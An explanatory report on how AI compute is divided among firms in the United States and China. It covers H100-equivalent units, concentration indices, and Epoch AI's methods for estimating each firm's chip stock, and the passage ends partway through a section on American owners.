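# How concentrated AI compute is among firms in the United States and China

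## What does it mean for a firm to hold a share of a country's AI compute?

AI compute is the capacity to do the calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised processors, known as accelerators or AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Comparisons between the United States and China usually use national totals, which don't show how compute is divided among firms in each country. One company may hold most of a country's chips, or a dozen rivals may each hold a small share.

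The division of compute among firms matters because a national total is a poor guide to the strength of a country's leading AI developer. Suppose a large country has ten million identical accelerators, split equally among five rival firms, so each owns two million. A small country has three million, and one firm owns 80% of them, or 2.4 million. The large country has more than three times as many chips, but the firm with the most chips is in the small country. Rivals do not normally pool their machines to train one model, so the size of the largest possible project depends more on a single firm's holding than on the country's total. The split matters much less for the volume of AI services a country can supply. It also matters to a government that wants to regulate its country's compute, because the government may have to deal with three companies or with thirty.

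### Accelerators, the compute stock and its unit

An accelerator is built to do many simple calculations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. The best-known Chinese family is Huawei's Ascend. For less familiar chips, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist that covered support for the low-precision number formats common in AI training, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, very fast memory, and a record of training a notable model.

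A firm's compute stock is the total capacity of the accelerators it holds on a given date, not just those it bought in the past year, so a company that spent heavily in 2023 and little since has a larger share of the stock than of recent sales. How much of the stock is in operation is uncertain because chips take weeks or months to start running after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that cumulative world sales had reached roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. This uncertainty affects firms' shares less than it affects totals, provided that firms install their chips at similar speeds.

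The H100-equivalent is the usual unit because a bare count of chips would treat a processor from 2020 and one from 2026 as equals. It takes its name from the H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022. Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the public estimates in this field, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. For a mixed fleet the results add up:

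Stock in H100-equivalents = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak speed of the type ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a firm with 500,000 H100s and 200,000 TPUv7s holds 500,000 + 460,000 = 960,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, or by their 16-bit speed if they cannot work in 8-bit numbers. An older Epoch estimate used 16-bit speeds for every chip. Because the choice of precision can change a firm's total, figures from different years are not always comparable.

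A chip reaches its peak speed only if its memory delivers numbers fast enough. In training, a chip does a lot of arithmetic with each number it loads, so arithmetic is usually the limit. When a model generates text, it produces one fragment of a word at a time and has to read its parameters from memory again for each new step, with much less arithmetic per number read. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to processor, is then often the limit.

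Measuring compute by memory bandwidth instead of peak speed can reverse a ranking. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists their bandwidths as 3.35 and 4.8 terabytes per second, which makes an H200 worth 1.43 H100s by that measure. If Firm A owns 1.2 million H100s and Firm B owns one million H200s, Firm A leads by 20% in peak speed, but Firm B leads by 19% in bandwidth. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China under US export rules, is far slower than an H100 at arithmetic but somewhat faster at reading memory. A comparison of the two countries therefore depends partly on the measure.

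Estimates of worldwide growth in AI compute depend heavily on the measure used. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure uses an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Firms with the newest fleets would probably gain share if everyone adopted this index. But no single replacement suits every use either. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that AI agents differ widely in how much arithmetic they need per unit of bandwidth, depending on the task and the model's design. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* makes the more basic objection that an operation on one chip design may do more useful work than an operation on another, and gives a FuriosaAI chip as its example. This objection applies most to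 unusual designs, and Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make up the vast majority of dedicated AI compute. Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate and most accurate for training.

### Four ways to assign a chip

Once chips are measured in a common unit, an analyst has to decide which firm or country to count them under. A chip can be counted under the firm that owns it, the firm that uses it, the country where it is located, or the country where its owner is headquartered.

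Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to xAI, an AI developer that is now part of SpaceX. In 2026 its rival Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, which Epoch AI put at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The owner and the user are different companies, but both are American and the site is in the United States. If the same machines were in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese developer, all four answers would differ.

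| Chips assigned by | Colossus 1 in Memphis | The same cluster in Malaysia with a Chinese tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| User | Anthropic | The Chinese developer |
| Country where the chips stand | United States | Malaysia |
| Country where the owner is based | United States | United States |

If a Chinese company trained its models on 300,000 H100-equivalents located outside China and owned by a foreign firm, those chips would not count toward China's total, whether compute is assigned by location or by the owner's home country. Epoch AI likewise excludes cloud compute outside China from its Chinese figures, even when the customers are Chinese.

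Counting by location shows which government controls the buildings and the power supply. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Pilz and colleagues had earlier estimated that the United States had about 75% and China about 15% in March 2025, using a dataset that covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity. They cautioned that location does not determine who uses a machine, since customers can reach many of these systems remotely.

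The American share of the world's AI compute is very likely larger when counted by the owner's home country than by location, because American hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres worldwide) often build abroad. By Epoch AI's count, five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about as much as is located in the whole United States, though the two figures differ in date and method. The 71% excludes other American owners such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips).

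Epoch AI uses "owner" loosely, assigning chips to the company that controls them without applying strict legal or financial tests. Outside investors own part of some xAI data centres, for example, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. An owner's home country can also be uncertain. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, describes Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China. If they do, a count by home country should perhaps assign many of its chips to China.

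Ranking firms by the compute they use can give a different order from ranking them by what they own, though use is harder to observe. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines a developer's use as the compute behind its research, training and inference (running finished models). At the end of 2025, Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, while OpenAI owned almost none. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million at that date (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), and Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, was using 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million). The difference is within the margin of error. The rest of Google's compute served cloud customers and products such as search and advertising.

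The rest of this report groups firms by the country where they are based and gives owner shares and user shares separately. An owner share is the part of a country's compute stock that belongs to a firm. A user share is the part that runs the firm's own work, whoever owns the chips. Adding the two together would count Colossus 1 twice, once for SpaceX and once for Anthropic. Chips that a Chinese developer rents from an American company stay in the American stock, and the rentals should be counted separately. "China" in these figures means companies with headquarters there, whether or not the Chinese state owns them.

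### Measuring concentration

The simplest measures are the top-firm share, which is the largest firm's percentage of the stock, and the four-firm share, which is the combined percentage of the four largest. Both are easy to read but omit information about how the stock is divided. For example, if four firms hold everything, the four-firm share is 100% whether each holds 25% or one holds 97%.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every firm's share. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the rules by which American agencies review mergers, defines it as the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, and s₁ to sₙ standing for the shares of n firms,

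HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI runs from near 0, when many firms each hold a tiny share, to 10,000, when one firm holds everything. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so a 40% share adds 1,600 points, while four 10% shares add only 400 in total. The HHI divided by 10,000 is the chance that two units of compute picked at random from the stock belong to the same firm.

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a country's AI compute, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and two randomly chosen units of compute have a 30% chance of sharing an owner. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of firms with equal shares that would produce the same HHI. Here it is about 3.3, compared with four actual firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits this interpretation to work by Adelman in 1969.

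Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the chip owners it groups as "Other", so the exact HHI can't be calculated, but it can be bounded. Suppose three firms are known to hold 30, 20 and 10%, and nobody knows who holds the remaining 40%. The known firms contribute 900 + 400 + 100 = 1,400. If the rest is split among many small holders, their squared shares add almost nothing and the HHI stays at about 1,400, equivalent to 7.1 effective firms. If one other firm holds all of it, that firm adds 1,600 and the HHI is 3,000, or 3.3 effective firms. Akimitsu always reports the lower HHI, counting the unassigned remainder in the total but not squaring it.

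Limiting how large the unnamed holders could be narrows the range. If none has more than 10%, the unassigned 40% can add at most 10 × 40 = 400 points, so the HHI lies between 1,400 and 1,800. Such a cap is often reasonable for American owners. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave is the largest neocloud but is smaller than the hyperscalers, and it shares the "Other" category with dozens of other neoclouds. However, some unassigned chips may belong to a firm already on the list, particularly where chips change hands off the books. If the 30% firm secretly held the whole remainder, its true share would be 70% and the HHI would be 5,400.

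Epoch's owner data put all Chinese companies into one category, so they don't show how compute is divided among firms in China. From that source alone, the Chinese HHI could be anywhere from near 0 to 10,000, which is the index's full range. Estimating it therefore requires evidence on individual companies.

Grouping the same data by firm or by country can also give opposite impressions of concentration. Akimitsu puts the HHI of the organisations that released frontier models in 2025 at about 490, which is very low. Chinese organisations released 48% of those models and American ones 41%, and those two shares alone give a country-level HHI of about 4,000.

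The American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. That level is equivalent to 5.6 equal firms, so a market of five equal firms (2,000) exceeds it and a market of six (1,667) does not. The threshold is a useful reference point for chip holdings, but it is not a test of whether they are too concentrated. Even in merger law, an HHI above 1,800 has no effect by itself. The agencies presume harm to competition when a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, and the companies may rebut that presumption.

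More importantly, the guidelines apply to a market, meaning a set of products customers can choose among, and a country's stock of chips is not a market in this sense. The TPUs that rank Google's search results are not for rent, an American customer may rent machines in Norway, and chips from 2022 remain in the stock long after buyers have moved on to newer ones. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a national concentration figure need not correspond to any antitrust market. Akimitsu's own HHI for cloud infrastructure, 1,410, uses revenue shares as a proxy for installed compute. It therefore leaves out Meta, which has no cloud division but owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

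## How are the chip stocks of individual firms estimated?

Companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they own, so analysts infer the number from figures that companies publish for other purposes, such as revenue, capital spending and electrical power. Analysts usually estimate how many chips of each type a manufacturer has sold, then work out who bought them. Some instead start from the data centres, either by counting the clusters that companies have announced or by dividing a site's power supply by the power each chip needs. Epoch AI combines nearly all of these methods and publishes its assumptions, so outsiders can see where its estimates could go wrong.

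### Dividing a chip maker's revenue by its prices

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset describes how to turn that revenue into a number of chips. The calculation starts from Nvidia's "Compute" revenue, which leaves out most networking equipment, and deducts a few percent for software and cloud services. Epoch AI then divides the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers tell investors each quarter, and applies an average price to each model:

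Chips of a type sold = hardware revenue × the type's share of that revenue ÷ average price of the type

If Nvidia earned $30 billion from hardware in a quarter and 70% of that came from a chip priced at $35,000, it sold 600,000 of those chips.

Price is the weak point in these estimates, because Nvidia does not publish a price list and large buyers negotiate. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, Epoch AI uses a price range of $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. For the same revenue, a price of $22,000 implies 36% more chips than a price of $30,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip by an amount outsiders can only guess.

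A rare disclosure from Nvidia allows a test of Epoch AI's model. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million Hopper chips (the H100 generation) and six million of the newer Blackwells, excluding China. Huang was counting each Blackwell as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the actual number was three million. For the same period, the model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% too low. If a Blackwell counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, the model understated the total compute by about 7%, which is a good result for a method that relies so heavily on reported prices.

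AMD's AI chip sales are harder to estimate because the company reports them together with sales of ordinary server processors. AMD said its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025 Epoch AI could only estimate that they made up 25 to 40% of data-centre revenue. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon, by contrast, publishes unit sales in its annual report and reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves roughly 110,000 accelerators.

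Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates of how many chips Huawei made, and these differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. The lower figure may cover only chips made in China without imported parts. Epoch AI's own figure is close to that of SemiAnalysis, whose estimate it considers the most detailed.

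### Splitting Nvidia's sales among its customers

Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. Knowing the names would help little, because many of these customers are server manufacturers that pass the chips on. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year came from companies based in Taiwan, but Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of those companies' share of its data-centre revenue.

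Nvidia discloses how much it sells to hyperscalers as a group. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip owners dataset, four large cloud companies (which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle) accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for most of 2025. In the quarter to January 2026, the top five, now including Meta, accounted for slightly over half. Epoch AI divides the group's share among its members using two outside estimates, one by Bloomberg analysts and one by the research firm Omdia.

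| Company | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Omdia's counts rescaled to shares of Nvidia's revenue | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's revenue | Epoch AI: share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | about 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | about 9% |
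| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | no estimate | 7–8% |

The Omdia and Bloomberg percentages are close partly because Epoch AI scaled Omdia's counts so that the five companies together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to fit Bloomberg's figures. Only the sizes of the five companies' shares relative to one another are therefore independent evidence. The two sources agree fairly well on these, and both put Microsoft's share at about twice Meta's.

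Epoch AI's shares are higher partly because they are shares of data-centre revenue, which was about 88% of Nvidia's total in 2024. Hyperscalers buy few gaming chips, so they account for a larger share of data-centre revenue than of total revenue. Epoch AI also raised several shares for 2025 so that they would add up to the group totals Nvidia had disclosed. Those totals provide little evidence of how to divide the revenue among the firms in each group. Amazon and Google get equal shares, for instance, although either may have cut back on Nvidia chips as it built more of its own.

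The last step converts a share of revenue into a share of chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less per server than smaller cloud companies, so they receive more chips for each dollar. If h is the hyperscalers' share of sales and d is their discount, then

Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5 and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Epoch AI multiplies each hyperscaler's chip count by this factor, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about the revenue shares.

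Pilz and colleagues used a simpler version of the same method to estimate Microsoft's stock at the end of 2024. They took Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue to be 19% and applied it to a total of 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s:

0.19 × 2.5 million = 475,000
0.19 × 4.5 million = 855,000

The upper figure is 1.8 times the lower one because the number of H100s sold is uncertain. The range does not account for any uncertainty in the 19%. The calculation assumes that Microsoft bought the same mix of products as Nvidia's average customer, paid the average price, and kept the same share for as long as Nvidia sold H100s. At least the first assumption is wrong, because Nvidia's total revenue includes gaming chips. Using Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue instead, which Epoch AI puts at 21%, raises the range to 525,000–945,000. The calculation also leaves out Microsoft's older Nvidia chips and those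 it bought from AMD.

### Capital spending as a check

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. Listed companies report it every quarter, and it gives another route to a chip count:

Chips bought = capital spending × share spent on accelerators ÷ average price

Companies do not publish what share of their spending goes to accelerators, and the estimated number of chips depends heavily on it. A company that spends $70 billion in a year and pays $40,000 per chip has bought about 610,000 chips if 35% of the money went to accelerators, or about 790,000 if 45% did.

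Epoch AI mostly uses capex to check its estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's sales. It converts a company's assumed share into dollars and checks whether the amount is a plausible part of that company's capex. With Meta's share fixed at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which is hard to believe when AI was driving up the company's spending. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also tried estimating Nvidia purchases directly from capex, which gave about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Both figures are roughly 15% below the shares it adopted, so the check supports the ratio between the two companies better than either share.

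The estimate for Oracle relies more on capex because few analysts have estimated its purchases. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, about half of the $72 billion Meta spent in the calendar year. A simple capex ratio would give Oracle about 6% of Nvidia's sales. But Oracle leases its data centres and told investors that the vast majority of its capex goes on equipment, so Epoch AI estimated 7 to 8%. That implies Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, about 250,000 H100-equivalents were running at a single site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI. That is about half of the nine months' purchases, a large share for one site, but OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer.

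The method works badly for Amazon and Google. Amazon's capex includes warehouses for its retail business, and both companies spend heavily on data centres for chips of their own design.

### Inferring custom chips from suppliers

Google does not disclose its TPU production, but it buys the chips from a listed company, Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders their manufacture. Epoch AI therefore estimates TPU production from Broadcom's accounts. In its 2025 fiscal year, Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for around $12 billion of the custom accelerator revenue.

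To get from dollars to chips, Epoch AI needs a price, which neither company publishes. It adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

Price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 for it if the seller's margin were 50%, and about $14,300 if it were 65%. If Google spent $12 billion on this chip alone, it would get 1.2 million chips at the lower price and 840,000 at the higher one. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000, and other sources report prices from $8,000 to $13,000.

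The mix of models adds a second uncertainty. An older TPU costs about a third as much as a TPUv7 and has far less computing power, so an estimate can be nearly right about the number of chips but far off about their total compute. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions after experts suggested that Google switches its production lines to new models faster than Epoch AI had thought. The *Changelog* (2026) for its sales dataset reports that the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their total compute by 36%.

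Analysts can quickly estimate TPU shipments from Broadcom's accounts. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Until the end of 2025, analysts could assign every TPU to Google, but they no longer can because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s to own directly. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to receive 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026 if output grows as forecast.

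Indirect estimates can be far off, as they were for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon designs these chips largely in-house, so no supplier's accounts are as useful for estimating their number as Broadcom's are for other chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It counted about one million at two large sites that Amazon had built mainly for Anthropic, then scaled up using guesses at Anthropic's share of the rest. A month later Amazon announced that the total was 1.4 million. The correction lowered the estimate of Amazon's stock by about 1.1 million chips, or some 700,000 H100-equivalents.

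Every accelerator needs advanced memory and packaging, which only a few factories supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components dataset estimates how much of this capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each used in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for that dataset acknowledges that the calculation starts from the same chip sales estimates and that any error in them carries through. The component figures therefore can't serve as an independent check on those estimates.

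### Counting known clusters

Analysts can also add up the chips in clusters that companies have announced or journalists have found. Before Epoch AI released its sales and owners data in 2026, the main public source of this kind was the April 2025 census by Pilz and colleagues. They used automated Google searches, existing lists of supercomputers and manual searches to find about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus and, when it started running, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. For each system, they looked for the owner, location, starting date, and number and type of chips. Epoch AI now maintains the data under the name GPU Clusters.

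A census of this kind records real machines at real sites and needs no assumptions about prices or customers, but it depends on what companies choose to announce. The census by Pilz and colleagues covered 10 to 20% of world capacity overall, but coverage varied widely between firms. It found 43% of Meta's stock, about 5% of Google's H100s and 3% of ByteDance's chips. If Meta and ByteDance each owned 500,000 chips, a census with those coverage rates would show 215,000 for Meta and 15,000 for ByteDance, making Meta's stock appear about 14 times as large.

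Pilz and colleagues believed that the split between countries was still broadly representative. The split between firms was clearly not representative, and they did not present it as a ranking of total stocks. Dividing each firm's known chips by its coverage rate does not correct this, because calculating the coverage rate already requires an estimate of the firm's total.

Those totals come from a table of claimed chip counts for the end of 2024, which is now mainly of historical interest. The Microsoft range of 475,000 to 855,000 dates from this comparison. The table lists 175,000 chips for CoreWeave, but the coverage rate printed for the company fits a total of 250,000. The larger number is almost certainly right, since CoreWeave reported 250,000 at the end of 2024 in the papers for its stock-market listing.

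The census is better suited to questions about individual machines. It included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs, but a much smaller share of compute overall. This is probably because developers publicise the clusters that train their best-known models.

### Dividing power by power per chip

Data-centre companies often announce their capacity in megawatts, and the number of chips follows from the power that each one needs:

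Chips = power available for computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

CoreWeave provides an unusually good calibration because it has disclosed both its chip count and its electrical power. According to Epoch AI, the company went from 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023 to 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The additional 197,000 chips therefore used 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts each. Nearly all were H100s or H200s, which are rated at 700 watts, so more than half of the electricity went to other equipment.

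In 2025 CoreWeave reported only its power capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. If all of the added power had gone to H100s, it would have supported about 333,000 of them. If it had all gone to Nvidia's newer B200s, which draw about 2,080 watts each, it would have supported only 236,000 chips, but those would equal nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents, almost 80% more computing power than the H100s would have provided.

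Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China, with a delay of a few weeks to a few months between purchase and use. This gave about 247,000 new chips, or 508,000 to 556,000 H100-equivalents. After adding the earlier chips, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed raised the estimate to 852,000.

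For companies that do not disclose their power, analysts estimate it from satellite images, permits and public statements about particular sites, which leads to larger errors. Epoch AI generally gives its data-centre estimates an 80% interval that extends by a factor of 1.5 in each direction. For example, it estimated that one Amazon site in Mississippi had about 320,000 Trainium2 chips, with an interval of 213,000 to 480,000. Epoch AI also uses site estimates for xAI, because nearly all the chips xAI owns are in two data centres around Memphis. Sites start running after their chips arrive, so this method tends to understate what xAI owns at a given date.

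Researchers can also use power figures to estimate how much compute a developer uses, even if it owns almost none of it. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that power among the chip models Nvidia had been selling and arrives at the 1.74 million H100-equivalents given earlier. The main risk is that the 1.9 gigawatts also covered cooling and other building loads, in which case the estimate would fall to just over one million. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant only the computing equipment.

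A developer's cloud bill provides a separate estimate:

Compute rented = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent per hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute and paying about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. This implies that it was using about 209,000 H100-equivalents. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the same method gives 1.64 million, very close to the estimate based on power. The two methods differed more for the end of 2024, with 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

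Neither method works for a laboratory inside a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, which has no separate cloud bill or public power figure. Epoch AI starts from the chips Google owns, subtracts about 30% for chips not yet running, and multiplies the remainder by the share it thinks DeepMind receives. It estimates that share at 46%, with an interval from 32 to 67%, and describes much of the estimate as guesswork.

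### What firms disclose themselves

A company's own count is usually the best evidence available, though its meaning is not always clear. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year and end the year with a stock equal to 600,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, Meta never confirmed that it met this target, though many people later quoted the 600,000 as its actual stock. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, but did not explain how it converted its chips into that unit.

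Amazon said in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean that they were running or only that they had arrived. The number also seemed to describe February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI estimates that these ambiguities might add an error of about 10%.

Statements about a competitor need more caution. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute relies on a power figure of 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. Epoch AI's range for that figure is 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain part of the gap.

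Press reports can give spending figures and chip counts that don't fit typical prices. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene, or $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI notes that such systems usually cost less than $50,000 per chip, so the $40 billion probably covered other equipment or more chips.

### Epoch AI's datasets

Epoch AI publishes the results in several linked datasets. It released the chip sales data on 8 January 2026, according to the news site The Decoder, and last updated them on 24 November. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) followed on 6 April, and the data on users came out in September.

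| Dataset | Scope | Listed separately | Grouped together or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | World sales, in most cases since 2022–2024 | Six chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei, Cambricon | Buyers; minor chip families |
| Chip owners | First quarter of 2022 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, xAI, CoreWeave | All Chinese companies; buyers of smuggled chips; "Other" |
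| Data centres | Individual large sites, a minority of world compute | Sites | Smaller and unidentified sites |
| Chip users | Five AI developers, end of 2024 and end of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, SpaceXAI | All other users |

The owners dataset, the closest thing to a public register of AI compute, gives separate figures for seven American companies but only a combined figure for Chinese companies. Epoch AI derives the combined figure from Nvidia's and AMD's sales of chips designed for the Chinese market and from estimates of Huawei's output. Chip makers' accounts provide some evidence on individual Chinese buyers. For example, Cambricon disclosed that one customer accounted for 79% of its revenue in 2024. Analysts widely believe the customer was ByteDance, and Epoch AI found that this percentage is consistent with a separate report that ByteDance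 bought about 20,000 chips.

The owners data leave out Cambricon's products and the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks that all the chip families missing from its sales data make up less than 10% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the owners data records that the first release counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about one million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI corrected this within ten days.

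Most of the intervals come from Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input, such as a price or a customer's share, from the range Epoch AI considers plausible, and calculates the chip stock. It repeats this thousands of times. The middle result becomes the headline estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90% interval. For Google's TPUs, the interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a figure has no interval when Epoch AI has not built a probabilistic model for it, so a missing interval does not mean the figure is more certain.

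An interval covers only the errors that the analyst thought to include, and some of Epoch AI's look too narrow. For CoreWeave's running chips at the end of 2025, the range is 758,000 to 805,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% either side of the central estimate. But Epoch AI's own check, based on the compute per megawatt at the Abilene site, gave 734,000, which is below the range. A mistake in Nvidia's total sales would also shift the estimates for all Nvidia customers in the same direction, which affects firms' shares less than their chip counts.

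### Commercial trackers

Several research firms sell more detailed data than any public source. SemiAnalysis sells estimates of chip production and a model of individual data centres, Omdia estimates how many chips each large customer buys, and IDC estimates shipments by manufacturer. Subscribers get figures for particular companies and quarters, but only a few numbers appear in the press or free articles, usually without the underlying model or a margin of error. Pilz and colleagues say they made their own census partly because the public cannot access SemiAnalysis' model.

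When two estimates of a firm's chip stock disagree, outsiders often cannot find out why. Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024. Since few of those can have been Trainium2s, about a million must have been older models. A SemiAnalysis chart implies only about 200,000 older chips. Epoch AI could not tell how Omdia had divided its total between models, so it kept the range from 200,000 to one million. The disagreement has little effect on the estimate of Amazon's total compute because the older chips are weak.

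The estimated split of AMD's chips among its customers comes mainly from Omdia, which estimates that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI suspects that both shares are too high, because two buyers rarely take 80% of a product. It has no better estimate, so it extends the shares to 2025, with a range of 30 to 60% for Meta.

This dependence makes agreement between public and commercial figures weaker evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI says that it relies significantly on the research that analysts share publicly, and warns against treating its data as a substitute for their paid research. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged Huawei's output, or Omdia has misjudged Meta's purchases, Epoch AI's estimates will probably contain much of the same error.

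## Which firms own the AI compute of the United States?

American firms owned roughly 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 85% of the AI compute that chip makers had sold worldwide. Google owned the most, with nearly 30% of the American total, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together owned more than three-quarters of it.

### The total and each owner's share

Epoch AI's owner data do not include a total for American firms, but the figures for individual owners allow a rough estimate. The seven American companies that Epoch AI lists separately held about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had bought about one million through official channels, just over 5% of the world's 20 million. The remaining 3.3 million or so belonged to owners that Epoch AI does not list, some American and some not.

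Two groups of unlisted owners are mostly foreign. The first is "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for investments in the AI capacity of countries other than the United States. According to Epoch AI, these accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, and its 2025 sales were nearly three times its 2024 sales, so it must have sold about nine million in 2025, 15% of which is about 1.3 million. The second group is Chinese buyers of smuggled chips, who obtained between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025.

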